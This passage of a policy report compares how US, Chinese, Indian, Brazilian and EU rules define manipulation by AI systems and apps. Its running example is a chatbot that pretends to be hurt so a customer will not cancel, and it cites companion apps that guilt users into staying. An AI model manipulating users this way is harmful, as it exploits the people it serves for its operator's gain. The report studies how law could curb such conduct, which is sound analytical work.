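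The FTC's unfairness policy also treats a small harm to many people as potentially substantial. This matters for the company whose chatbot acts hurt, because the FTC may add together a million unwanted monthly fees, which might not amount to significant harm under the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act. The customer's ability to avoid the injury is a greater obstacle to an FTC case, since the company could argue that she only had to repeat that she wanted to cancel.

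In June 2023 the FTC sued Amazon over Prime, its subscription for faster delivery and other services. The FTC used the term "dark patterns" and described manipulative designs in its complaint, but based its legal claims on unfairness and on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010. Among other things, that law requires online sellers of automatically renewing subscriptions to disclose the terms clearly before taking billing information, get informed consent and offer a simple way to stop the charges.

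The FTC alleged that Amazon had enrolled millions of people without their consent by making it hard to find the option to shop without Prime, and that it had deliberately complicated cancellation. Amazon staff called the cancellation procedure "Iliad", after Homer's long poem, and it took customers through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. On 17 September 2025 the judge ruled that Amazon had broken the 2010 law by collecting billing information before disclosing Prime's terms. The rest of the case went to trial the following week, and the parties settled after a few days.

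Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, without admitting wrongdoing. It must provide a clear button for declining Prime and may no longer label that button "No, I don't want Free Shipping". California's privacy agency had removed a very similar line from its examples. Amazon must also make cancelling as easy as signing up.

Because the parties settled, no court decided whether Iliad was manipulative. The narrow 2010 rule was the most useful, because it let the FTC compare Amazon's screens with a list of duties. But narrow rules have gaps. If a chatbot says once that it is hurt and then cancels the subscription, the procedure may still be simple, so the FTC would have to return to the broader tests. It could argue that the chatbot's statement was deceptive, but it would need to show that a reasonable customer might believe the statement and act on it.

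The FTC also tried to extend the cancellation rules to almost all subscriptions, online and offline. An appeals court struck down this "click-to-cancel" rule in July 2025 because the agency had skipped a required preliminary analysis of the rule's costs and alternatives. The judges did not reject any of its definitions.

### Two Texas bills

Texas state representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican, filed HB 1709 on 23 December 2024. Most of the bill concerned discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. It also banned manipulation, in wording taken almost word for word from the EU's AI Act. After heavy criticism, Capriglione replaced the bill in March 2025 with a shorter one, HB 149, which Governor Greg Abbott signed on 22 June 2025. Both bills are titled the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, but their clauses on manipulation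 have little in common.

| Element | HB 1709, as filed in December 2024 | HB 149, as signed in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Subliminal, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" | Any technique that incites or encourages |
| Awareness | "Beyond a person's consciousness", for subliminal techniques only | No condition |
| Intent | Objective or effect | "Intentionally aims" |
| Effect on the decision | Impaired ability to decide, leading to a different decision | No condition |
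| Harm | "Significant harm", actual or likely | None has to occur, but the aim must be self-harm, harm to another person or crime |
| Protected persons | Anyone | Anyone |
| Scope | Excludes small businesses | Includes small businesses |

HB 149 dropped every condition that separated manipulation from persuasion. The section is still headed "Manipulation of human behavior", but it is closer to a ban on incitement. Someone who deploys a chatbot to give users honest reasons for committing a crime breaks the law, even if no user follows the advice. A company whose chatbot tricks a pensioner into handing over her savings does not break it, because she neither hurts anyone nor commits a crime.

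The new intent requirement matters if a companion chatbot, trained to keep people talking, begins to encourage a user's thoughts of suicide. Under HB 1709, the attorney general could have relied on the effect of a manipulative technique, but HB 149 requires someone to have intended that effect. The Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that favours AI regulation, warned in *The revised guide to TRAIGA 2.0, the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025) that such intent would be "very hard to prove".

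Other provisions make enforcement harder still. Only the attorney general can sue, after giving the company 60 days to correct the violation, and the law presumes that the company used reasonable care. But the attorney general can demand a description of the system's purpose, training data and safeguards after a single consumer complaint. *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation* (Ferraro and Saber, 2025) describes the law as combining prohibitions on only a few intentional harms with wider powers to investigate. Those powers might produce the evidence of intent that the law requires.

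#### A clause that disappeared in committee

Texas moved from European wording to incitement in two steps. As filed in March 2025, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* had two sections on manipulation. One banned the intentional incitement of self-harm, violence or crime. The other kept HB 1709's heading about circumventing "informed decision-making", but banned only the intentional use of deceptive trade practices, as an existing Texas law defines them.

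This might have been a workable compromise. The existing law lists many deceptive practices, so judges would not have had to work out what "subliminal" means. The Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis* records that a House committee removed the section but gives no reason. The deletion probably made little difference to consumers, because the existing law still applies to traders who deceive them with AI, but it removed the bill's last clause about how people make decisions.

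#### Who objected, and to what

The clearest attack on the definition came from the Texas law firm Fulton Jeang, whose *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025) called "subliminal techniques" an opaque concept and the surrounding language "swampy", and praised the replacement wording as more precise. In Bloomberg Government's *Overbroad Texas AI Bill Threatens Innovation and Economic Growth* (2025), the lawyer Oliver Roberts opposed bans on manipulation and several other uses of AI because he thought legislators should prohibit harmful activity whether or not it involves AI. He also feared that blanket bans would stop useful technology before anyone understood its benefits.

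For most opponents, however, manipulation was a side issue. *Texas Plows Ahead*, policy analyst Dean Ball's long critique of HB 1709 in Hyperdimensional, mentions "subliminal manipulation" only once, in a list of banned uses. Ball concentrated on liability for discrimination, compulsory reports and a powerful new regulator. More than 20 policy organisations signed a letter against an earlier draft. In the passages that Americans for Tax Reform published, the signatories object to restrictive rules and compliance costs.

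MultiState's *Scaled Back AI Governance Bill Sent to Texas Governor* (2025) attributes Capriglione's decision to abandon HB 1709 to industry pushback against requirements that companies considered vague and too broad. The Transparency Coalition places the turning point in February 2025, when fellow Republicans responded to the technology lobby's new alliance with President Trump. In testimony on the new bill, James Czerniawski of Americans for Prosperity, a free-market group, thanked Capriglione for removing provisions that "numerous groups, including ours" had flagged, but still asked the committee to reject the bill (Czerniawski, 2025).

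The ban on manipulation therefore seems to have been dropped mainly because it was part of an unpopular bill. Critics could reasonably object that "subliminal" was vague, but that does not explain why Texas also dropped a separate ban on exploiting people's personal characteristics to distort their behaviour. HB 149's reliance on intent also drew criticism from NetChoice, a trade association representing large internet companies, which complained that the bill's "unclear definition" of intent could make developers liable when users prompted a system to produce something illegal. The final law protects a company if another person uses its system in a prohibited way.

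### California's companion-chatbot bills

In 2025, California legislators considered two bills on companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance. Senator Steve Padilla's SB 243 originally had the more direct rule on manipulation. It would have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent a chatbot from giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals or "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243*.

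One half of that rule was much more precise than the other. Rewards at unpredictable intervals are a recognisable technique, used in slot machines, and an investigator could look for them in a chatbot's design. But a chatbot that remembers a user's problems and gives good advice is also "encouraging increased engagement", and the clause did not distinguish this from making users feel guilty for saying goodbye. A court would have had to decide which steps against engagement were reasonable.

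An industry coalition led by the trade group TechNet opposed the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025). By the version of 4 September 2025, the bill no longer included its reward and engagement clause. CalMatters' bill tracker, which combines the old and new texts, shows a notice that the chatbot is artificial in its place. The bill still described its aim as addressing "emotional manipulation risks", but the duties it listed were about disclosure, self-harm and protecting minors.

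Legislators dropped both the words about engagement and the ban on unpredictable rewards. This suggests that vagueness was not the only problem, since they could have fixed it by deleting only the words about engagement. The bill became easier for some companies to accept, and Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* reports that two industry groups came to embrace it as an alternative to the stricter AB 1064. TechNet continued to oppose both bills.

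Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025. Operators of companion chatbots must tell users that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might otherwise think it human, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. They must remind users they know are minors to take breaks, and must take measures against sexually explicit material. People injured by a violation can sue. The definition of a companion chatbot excludes bots that a business uses only for customer service, such as those that handle cancellations.

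#### AB 1064 and the governor's veto

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064 dealt only with children. Her fact sheet, *Protecting Children from Harmful AI Chatbots* (California State Assembly), named chatbots that manipulate a child into harmful behaviour or cause "a harmful emotional attachment". The Senate later removed several provisions that had raised opposition and limited the bill to "the most egregiously harmful behaviors" (California Legislature, *AB 1064*, 2025). The amended bill prohibited companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain listed behaviours, such as encouraging self-harm or violence or holding sexually explicit conversations. The list also included optimising engagement in a way that overrode the other safeguards, so the bill kept a small part of the idea that SB 243 had lost.

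Newsom vetoed AB 1064 on the day he signed SB 243. In his veto message, he supported the bill's goal but said its restrictions were so broad that they might unintentionally ban minors from using these products entirely. That reading was plausible because a general-purpose language model is foreseeably capable of producing almost any text if a user tries hard enough, and the bill set no threshold for how often this had to happen. The problem was therefore the word "capable" more than any definition of manipulation, and legislators could have addressed it by requiring reasonable safeguards, as they did elsewhere.

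In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025), the bill's sponsor, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, instead blamed a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign". State filings give some idea of the scale of the lobbying but not its effect. TechNet and the Chamber of Progress each reported spending nearly $200,000 on lobbying in the first half of 2025, according to Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*, but those sums covered many other bills too.

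#### Successors and other states

Padilla and Bauer-Kahan returned with SB 1119, a children's safety bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) presents both earlier bills as background to it. The Senate approved the bill 39 to 0, and the Assembly passed an amended version on 31 August 2026, the last step recorded in LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026). A second bill, SB 300, which would amend the duties in SB 243, passed the Senate 38 to 0 in January.

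New York adopted its law on AI companions before California did, and the two laws have similar transparency and safety rules, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025). New York's law requires operators to remind users that they are not talking to a human and to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts. Like SB 243 as signed, it regulates the setting in which manipulation might happen but does not ban manipulation itself.

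In 2026, Washington State revived the idea that California had dropped from SB 243, but applied it only to minors and described what the chatbot does. House Bill 2225, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires operators to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques". The bill's examples include a chatbot that simulates distress, loneliness or guilt when the user wants to end a conversation or delete an account. This covers several of the farewell tactics that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps.

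### The First Amendment

The First Amendment to the US Constitution prevents government from restricting speech without strong justification, which affects how American legislators write about manipulation. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that kept drug companies from using doctors' prescription records for marketing. The majority held that a state may not silence speech because the state finds it "too persuasive". A legislature that wants to ban manipulative speech therefore has to identify something wrong with the speech other than its persuasiveness.

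Drafters can most easily avoid First Amendment problems by staying close to speech that courts already leave unprotected. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, lists fraud, defamation, true threats, speech that forms part of a crime and incitement to immediate lawbreaking, but there is no exception for manipulation. Several of these categories also depend on the speaker's state of mind. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a state may punish someone for advocating crime only if the speech is directed to inciting imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a state must prove at least recklessness to convict someone of making threats.

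This helps explain HB 149's wording, which lists harms that resemble incitement and requires intent. Under HB 1709, a court would have had to decide whether a message had impaired somebody's judgement. But the word "encourage" in HB 149 still covers more than *Brandenburg* allows. In 2014 the Minnesota Supreme Court considered the case of William Melchert-Dinkel, who had posed online as a suicidal nurse and urged people to kill themselves. The court struck down the state's ban on encouraging or advising suicide as too broad and upheld only the ban on assisting it.

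A Texas court might uphold the new law, HB 149, by reading it narrowly. The US Supreme Court did this in *United States v. Hansen* (2023), where it interpreted a ban on "encouraging" illegal immigration as covering only intentional solicitation or assistance of particular unlawful acts. HB 149 would suit a similar reading because its text already requires intent.

The First Amendment gives advertising and sales talk less protection than other speech. Under *Central Hudson* (1980), government may ban misleading commercial speech and may regulate other commercial speech if the rule directly serves a substantial interest and restricts no more than necessary. This is why the FTC can act against deceptive sellers based on the effect of their claims, without proving intent. The Constitution therefore does not require every law on manipulation to include an intent requirement. A ban limited to consumer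 transactions would be constitutionally safer than HB 1709, which could also have applied to political persuasion.

Disclosure duties are even safer from First Amendment challenges. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court used a more lenient test to allow states to require factual, uncontroversial information in advertising. The notice required by SB 243 fits that model better than an order to make a chatbot less engaging would.

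### Vagueness

A law can also fail because people cannot tell what it prohibits. In *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), the Supreme Court explained that a vague law may trap innocent people and leave police and judges to apply their own preferences. A similar concern led Italy's Constitutional Court to abolish *plagio*. American courts tolerate more vagueness in economic regulation and laws with civil penalties, but less where a law might discourage speech. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Court added that requiring intent can reduce vagueness, since someone who means to do what the law prohibits has less reason to claim surprise.

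Drafters have a strong reason to add intent, but a ban on "intentionally manipulating" people would still leave a company to guess what manipulation is. FIRE made a similar objection to Texas bills on election media in 2025, arguing that they never defined "deceptive" and gave prosecutors "a blank check," which it expected them to use selectively. Listing specific acts, such as encouraging suicide, or harms, such as an unwanted charge, addresses the problem more directly.

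California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022 shows how these objections can delay a broad clause. One clause of the Act prohibits dark patterns that lead children to do something a business knows, or has reason to know, is "materially detrimental" to their health or well-being. NetChoice sued, and a federal judge blocked the Act in September 2023. An appeals court partly reversed the decision in August 2024 because the judge had not properly considered whether a dark pattern is speech. The judge blocked the whole Act again in March 2025, and the litigation has continued since.

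California has had more success with a law that avoids the term. A 2024 statute restricts "addictive feeds" for minors and defines such feeds by whether a platform selects content using information about the user. An engineer can determine that without deciding whether the feed manipulates anybody. In September 2025 the same appeals court let most of the law stand against NetChoice's challenge, although it blocked a rule about showing the number of likes.

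Speech objections also affected HB 149. A clause in its March version would have restricted how online services moderate political posts. Czerniawski told the committee that the clause conflicted with *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about what to display as protected expression. The law that the Texas Legislature passed does not include the clause.

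Courts have not settled the basic question of whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to sue Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, over her son's suicide. The judge declined to hold, at that early stage, that a chatbot's output is speech, and the parties later settled. If other courts decide the output is protected, Washington will have to show that its list for minors is narrow enough. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected California's ban on selling violent video games to children partly because the state's studies showed correlation without proving that the games caused harm. Washington would need better evidence than that to show that chatbots harm children by pleading with them to stay.

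## How did China, India and Brazil define manipulation?

Chinese and Indian regulators wrote their own rules on manipulation, and each went from a consultation draft to a final text in less than four months. Brazil's AI bill has to pass both chambers of Congress and is still not law more than three years after its introduction. The drafters also started with different ideas of manipulation. The Chinese rules concern chatbots that form emotional ties with users, the Indian rules name specific tricks used in shops and apps, and the Brazilian bill borrowed the European idea of subliminal techniques.

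### Emotional traps in China

On 27 December 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (2025), published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with people. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, called the draft a significant expansion of Chinese AI regulation, which initially focused on controlling online content.

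Article 7 of the draft barred providers from harming users' dignity and mental health through "verbal violence, emotional manipulation" and similar means. It also barred them from using "algorithmic manipulation", misleading information or "emotional traps" to induce users to make "unreasonable decisions". The draft defined none of these terms.

The emotional manipulation clause contains a technique and a harm, while the one on emotional traps contains techniques and an effect on the decision. Neither requires that the user be unaware of the influence or sets a minimum for the damage. The word "unreasonable" is the weakest part, because it describes the decision and not the user's ability to make it. The quality of a decision doesn't show whether someone was manipulated, since people can make foolish decisions after good advice and sensible ones after being tricked. An official applying the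 clause would have to judge, for example, whether it is reasonable to spend every evening and half a salary on a chatbot. Italy's Constitutional Court saw the same danger in the offence of *plagio*.

Article 9 barred providers from having "design goals" of replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology or inducing dependence. This is close to an intent standard, so a company could argue that dependence was a side effect rather than a goal.

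The Cyberspace Administration supplemented these broad clauses with specific requirements. Providers would have had to assess how dependent their users were, intervene when they found addiction, and remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use. They could not have offered elderly users simulations of those users' relatives. Companion services would have needed an easy exit and could not have obstructed users who wanted to leave. An inspector could have checked most of these requirements with a test account and a clock. An app that tried to make users feel guilty for saying goodbye and kept the conversation going, as some of those audited by De Freitas and colleagues did, would probably have broken the exit rule, without anyone having to decide whether guilt is an emotional trap.

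The draft also required larger providers to submit safety assessments covering their compliance with Articles 8 to 20, which include the duties on dependence and exit but not the bans in Article 7. The regulator would therefore have received evidence from companies about the measurable duties but would have had to find most of its own evidence of manipulation.

#### What changed in the final text

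The Cyberspace Administration and four other agencies issued the final Measures on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. The clearest narrowing is in their scope. The draft did not contain the word "continuous", but Article 2 now applies to services offering "continuous" emotional interaction, according to the translation in *Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interactive Services* (2026) by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa.

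The Carnegie Endowment had asked whether the draft covered only AI companions or virtually all chatbots, and Jia and Long (2026), in *Quick Comments on the Draft Interim Measures*, written for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, had thought "emotional interaction" might need clarifying. The added word settles part of this. Latham & Watkins explain in *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* that the Measures exclude services without a lasting emotional exchange, such as automated customer service. The draft might have covered the chatbot that acts hurt when a customer cancels, but its owner can now argue that it only provides customer service. California's SB 243 also excludes this kind of chatbot.

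The final rules added a protection for children by barring services from generating content for minors that could encourage unsafe behaviour, trigger extreme emotional responses or promote harmful habits, according to Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026). The draft required a special mode for minors and a guardian's consent to companion services, but had no such rule on content. The duties on design seem to have survived in some form, since Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services* classes the new Article 10 as a design requirement. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Regulatory Thread and Compliance Boundaries of Human-like AI Interaction*, describe inducement through human likeness as the central risk that the final rules address. The regulators therefore still targeted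 this risk, but had fewer services to supervise.

According to Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), an official of the Cyberspace Administration said the Measures were meant to promote the sound development and regulated use of such services. That aim is general enough to fit almost any edit. The word "continuous" more likely came from uncertainty over which chatbots the draft covered, though this is an inference from the timing and the text.

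Legal scholars still consider the definitions inadequate. Dong and Wang (2026), in *Precision Regulation of Anthropomorphic AI Interactive Services and Its Realisation*, propose a general definition combined with a list of examples. They also criticise the Measures for using a single standard to identify vulnerable groups, and would consider a user's mental condition as well. That would help lonely or grieving adults, who may be easy to exploit even though they are neither children nor elderly.

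### India's list of tricks

In 2023, India had combined a general definition with a list, though for online commerce, not AI. The Ministry of Consumer Affairs took comments on its *Draft Guidelines for Prevention and Regulation of Dark Patterns, 2023* (2023) from 6 September to 5 October that year. The final version, the Central Consumer Protection Authority's *Guidelines for Prevention and Regulation of Dark Patterns, 2023* (2023), took effect on 30 November.

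India's general definition describes a dark pattern as a deceptive design or practice on a platform that is "designed to mislead or trick users" into doing something they did not originally intend, by "subverting or impairing the consumer autonomy, decision making or choice". The second phrase is very close to the wording of the American DETOUR Act. The practice must also amount to a misleading advertisement, an unfair trade practice or a violation of consumer rights. The definition includes a technique, a purpose and an effect on the decision, but no separate harm threshold. It applies to platforms that systematically offer goods or services in India, and to sellers and advertisers.

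An enforcer rarely needs all of this, because clause 5 treats anyone who engages in a practice listed in the annexure as using a dark pattern. One listed practice is "confirm shaming", which means using words or other means to create fear, shame, ridicule or guilt so that a user buys something or continues a subscription. The chatbot that acts hurt fits this entry almost word for word. Of the other definitions discussed so far, only Washington State's list describes the chatbot's message as directly, and it protects only minors.

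#### Longer and more cautious

The draft listed ten practices and the final text lists thirteen. Fox Mandal's *Consumer Body Notifies Guidelines on Dark Patterns* reports that, after consulting stakeholders, the Authority added trick questions, rogue malware and "SaaS billing", which covers recurring charges that a software company collects as quietly as possible. The Authority also extended "forced action" to include making people hand over personal information to buy what they came for.

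Other edits narrowed the list. Unlike the draft, the final version covers confirm shaming only when it is "primarily for the purpose of making commercial gains by subverting consumer choice". This condition may be meant to protect warnings that frighten people for good reason, such as a notice that a flight ticket cannot be refunded. The Authority also rewrote the entry on nagging to refer to commercial gains and to exempt interruptions that the user has permitted.

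The final annexure states that its practices and illustrations "provide only guidance" and are not a binding interpretation of law. This is hard to reconcile with clause 5, which makes the same list decisive. A company could argue that matching an entry is not enough to prove a violation. But clause 7 gives the Authority the final decision on any ambiguity in the guidelines, so the company would have to make that argument on appeal.

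Indian drafters also treated overlapping laws in the opposite way to the EU. Clause 6 applies the guidelines "in addition to" any other law on the same practice, so a cookie banner that falls outside Article 25 of the Digital Services Act could still be a dark pattern in India. One of the guidelines' examples of nagging is constantly asking users to accept cookies with no option to refuse.

#### How the Authority uses the list

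Enforcement started slowly but has become regular. In August 2026 the government told parliament that the Authority had penalised nine platforms and collected about 2 million rupees, roughly $20,000 (IANS, *CCPA cracks down on dark patterns*, 2026). These sums are tiny for companies of this size, and the orders to change a screen probably matter more. The airline IndiGo changed its button for declining an extra from "No I will take risk" to "No, I will not add to the trip".

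The case closest to the cancellation chatbot concerned McAfee, which sells antivirus software. Customers whose subscriptions were ending saw two main options, "Renew Now" and "Accept Risk". The Ministry of Consumer Affairs' *CCPA Acts Against Dark Patterns on Digital Platforms* (2026) reports that the Authority fined McAfee 100,000 rupees for confirm shaming, interface interference, a trick question and forced action. The Authority reasoned that "Accept Risk" implied a threat to customers who did not renew, and that McAfee could not justify or guarantee that threat.

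This is a debatable example of manipulation, because a computer without security updates may well be at greater risk, and a truthful warning about this would be persuasion. The Authority's stronger argument was that customers had no clearly visible, neutral way to decline. Its finding of forced action stretches the definition, which covers making people buy something extra, sign up for an unrelated service or share personal data. The ministry's summary cites no evidence about how many customers renewed because of the wording.

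The education company PhysicsWallah paid 500,000 rupees in a case that tested the new requirement of commercial gain. It had added a ten-rupee donation to its own foundation at checkout and shown emotional messages about children's education, healthcare and marriages. According to IndiaLaw's *Dark Patterns in Ed-Tech*, users saw the foundation's material when they clicked a link labelled "Know More". The Authority classed the messages as confirm shaming, although describing a charity's work to someone who has asked about it is fairly ordinary persuasion. The preselected donation was a much clearer violation, because the entry on "basket sneaking" specifically covers adding a donation without consent. The requirement of commercial gain evidently did not stop the Authority from acting, even though the money went to a foundation.

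### Brazil's unfinished bill

In Brazil, Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced bill 2338/2023 in May 2023, based on a draft by a committee of jurists. The word "subliminal" in its clause on manipulation came from the EU's proposal. The clause would have banned AI systems that use subliminal techniques with the aim or effect of inducing people to behave in ways harmful to their health or safety, or contrary to the law's founding principles.

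Like the EU Council, the Brazilian drafters accepted either intent or effect. They did not define "subliminal", so the word could be read in either the narrow or the broad sense. The clause's reference to founding principles, which included consumer protection, left the harm element far more open than the European drafts did. A judge could have read it as covering a purely financial loss, or found it too vague to support a ban.

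The Senate passed an amended bill on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. *Informativo Semanal* (2025), a bulletin from the industry association Abinee, shows that a special committee was at work by September 2025. On 9 June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote until the two chambers reached an understanding (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). The rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still writing his report (Correio do Povo, *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*, 2026). The Chamber does not appear to have voted since. If it amends the bill, the Senate has to consider the changes.

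Some of the unresolved disputes over the bill are about subjects far from manipulation. In July 2026 IAB's *Indicação 76/2026* (2026), from a national lawyers' institute, discussed the possible removal of the bill's copyright section, which covers the use of protected works to train AI systems. The Conselho de Comunicação Social (2026), an advisory council of Congress, approved an August hearing on how the bill would affect the media. A bargain over another issue could therefore change the manipulation clause or delay it for years, and Texas lost most of its own clause in a similar way.

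### What a regulator would have to prove

The table compares the clause in each country that comes closest to a ban on manipulating someone's decision. The Chinese clause is from the 2025 draft, the Brazilian clause is from the bill as introduced, and the Indian clause is from the rule in force.

| Element | China: emotional traps | India: confirm shaming | Brazil: subliminal techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
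| Technique | Algorithmic manipulation, misleading information, "emotional traps" and similar means | Creating fear, shame, ridicule or guilt | Subliminal techniques |
| Awareness | No condition | No condition | Implied by "subliminal" |
| Intent | Not stated | Mainly commercial gain | Aim or effect |
| Effect on the decision | An "unreasonable" decision | A purchase or a continued subscription | Harmful or prohibited behaviour |
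| Harm | No condition | No condition | To health, safety or the law's principles |
| Protected persons | Any user | Any user of a platform | Any person |
| Scope | Human-like services with emotional interaction | Platforms, sellers and advertisers | AI systems |

India's regulator has the easiest task. In the case of the chatbot that acts hurt, the regulator could show the message, explain how it creates guilt and point to the company's interest in keeping the subscription. The text refers to a nudge that "results in" a purchase or renewal, which may seem to require proof that somebody stayed, but the McAfee decision suggests that the Authority will infer this from the screen.

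The Authority may also expect the company to supply evidence. In September 2026 it fined the ride-hailing service Rapido a million rupees over prompts such as "Higher the price, higher the chance of getting a ride", shown after the app had quoted a fare. *CCPA fines Rapido Rs 10 lakh over misleading fare prompts, dark patterns* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that Rapido called the extra payment voluntary and said its matching algorithm worked independently of the amount offered. That defence cast doubt on the prompt's own claim. The Authority rejected it, noting that Rapido had no data showing that a higher offer improved a customer's chances. A company would have even more trouble finding data to support a chatbot's claim to be hurt.

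A Chinese official applying the draft's clause would have had to show that the service fell within the rules, that it set an emotional trap and that the user's decision was unreasonable. The exit rule would have required much less proof against a companion app that kept users from leaving. In Brazil, a regulator using the 2023 clause would first have to persuade a court that a message the customer had read was subliminal. It would then have to connect a lost monthly fee to the law's founding principles, since the fee harms neither her health nor her safety.

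## How is manipulation defined in the rules for AI developers?

The Chinese, Indian and Brazilian rules mostly address whoever offers a service to the user. But a company whose chatbot manipulates users by acting hurt probably rents its language model from a developer such as OpenAI or Google, which also sells access to banks, schools and game studios. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess what harm a model could cause across the EU and to reduce the risk. A developer that neglects this breaks the law even if its model never manipulates anyone.

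The Act calls these dangers systemic risks. They must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either a model's reach or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The articles that impose the duty do not mention manipulation, which entered the rules through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can sign to show how they comply. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) describes the Code as a tool to help companies while outside bodies develop technical standards.

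### From "persuasion" to "harmful manipulation"

The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. They published three drafts and a final text within nine months, and received 354 submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second.

| | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Persuasion and manipulation | Large-scale, harmful manipulation | Harmful manipulation | Harmful manipulation |
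| Technique | Persuasion, manipulation, disinformation | Manipulation, such as coordinated campaigns | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive | "Persuasion, deception, or personalised targeting" |
| Intent | No condition | No condition | Expressly irrelevant | "Strategic" distortion |
| Effect | No condition | No condition | A decision the person would not otherwise have taken | Distorted behaviour or beliefs |
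| Harm | To democratic values and human rights | To fundamental rights or democratic values | Significant and on a large scale, actual or reasonably likely | No separate threshold |
| Who is affected | Society | Society | Any persons, if the harm is large in scale | Large populations or high-stakes decision-makers |

The November draft listed six systemic risks, including "facilitation of large-scale persuasion and manipulation", according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Releases First Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). Mondaq's summary mentions disinformation, loss of trust in the media and oversimplified knowledge, and the law firm Gilbert + Tobin gives election interference as an example. Treating persuasion as a risk was awkward because most large-scale persuasion is legal and some is useful. The name would have covered a chatbot that convinced thousands of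 smokers to quit by giving them accurate information.

In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, the experts removed "persuasion" from the name of the risk and added "harmful". Persuasion became one of the capabilities that a developer should consider when analysing a risk. The experts explained that capabilities are not risks in themselves and that many also matter for beneficial uses.

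The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) brought its definition of manipulation close to the ban in Article 5 of the AI Act. It borrowed the test of whether a person's decision was changed and the requirement of significant harm, and referred developers to the Commission's new guidelines on prohibited practices. Its rule of thumb was that the risk existed unless a developer could rule out "without reasonable doubt" that its model would enable an AI system to use the prohibited techniques. Hardly any developer could rule that out for a model that can write almost any text a customer asks for, so the rule of thumb would have covered nearly every advanced model despite the detailed definition.

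The March draft also dropped large-scale illegal discrimination from the list of risks that every signatory had to assess. The experts considered some of the omitted risks serious but thought that other laws, or other parts of the AI Act, dealt with them better. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the digital rights group CDT, objected that the Act itself gives discrimination and harm to privacy as examples of systemic risk. The experts kept manipulation on the compulsory list, even though consumer law and Article 5 of the AI Act already cover much of it. By contrast, the EU had excluded most dark patterns from Article 25 of the Digital Services Act on the grounds that other laws covered them.

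The final text of 10 July 2025 dropped most of the borrowed test. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines harmful manipulation as the risk that a model will enable a "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" aimed at large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. The distortion can occur through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, and the definition emphasises long conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

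This definition is wider than the March version in some ways. It covers beliefs as well as behaviour, and a developer doesn't have to ask whether anyone would have decided differently. It also brings back persuasion, now as a means of distortion. But it is narrower about who has to be affected, and "strategic" suggests that somebody, or perhaps the model, is following a plan. The definition also relies on "strategic" to distinguish a disinformation campaign from a chatbot that helps smokers quit, but the Code's glossary does not define the term.

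The experts' statement accompanying the final text does not explain the change. A likely reason is that the Article 5 test suits an authority investigating what has happened to an identifiable group of users. A developer testing a model before release has no such users and can only estimate what the model would enable others to do.

The European Partnership for Democracy (2025), a network of organisations that support democracy, welcomed the reference to harmful manipulation. It pointed out that the AI Act treats a system as high-risk for elections only if someone intended it to influence them, which is hard to prove for a system with many uses. The Code partly avoids this problem because it requires developers to examine what their models can do, whatever the developers intended.

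### What signatories have to test

A signatory cannot decide that manipulation is irrelevant to its model. Harmful manipulation is one of four "specified" risks that every signatory must assess, along with cyber attacks, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The work has several steps:

1. Write scenarios of how the model could contribute to large-scale manipulation.
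2. Collect evidence that does not depend on the model, for example from past incidents, published research and interviews.
3. Test the model with state-of-the-art methods, such as simulations, experiments with people, or red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour.
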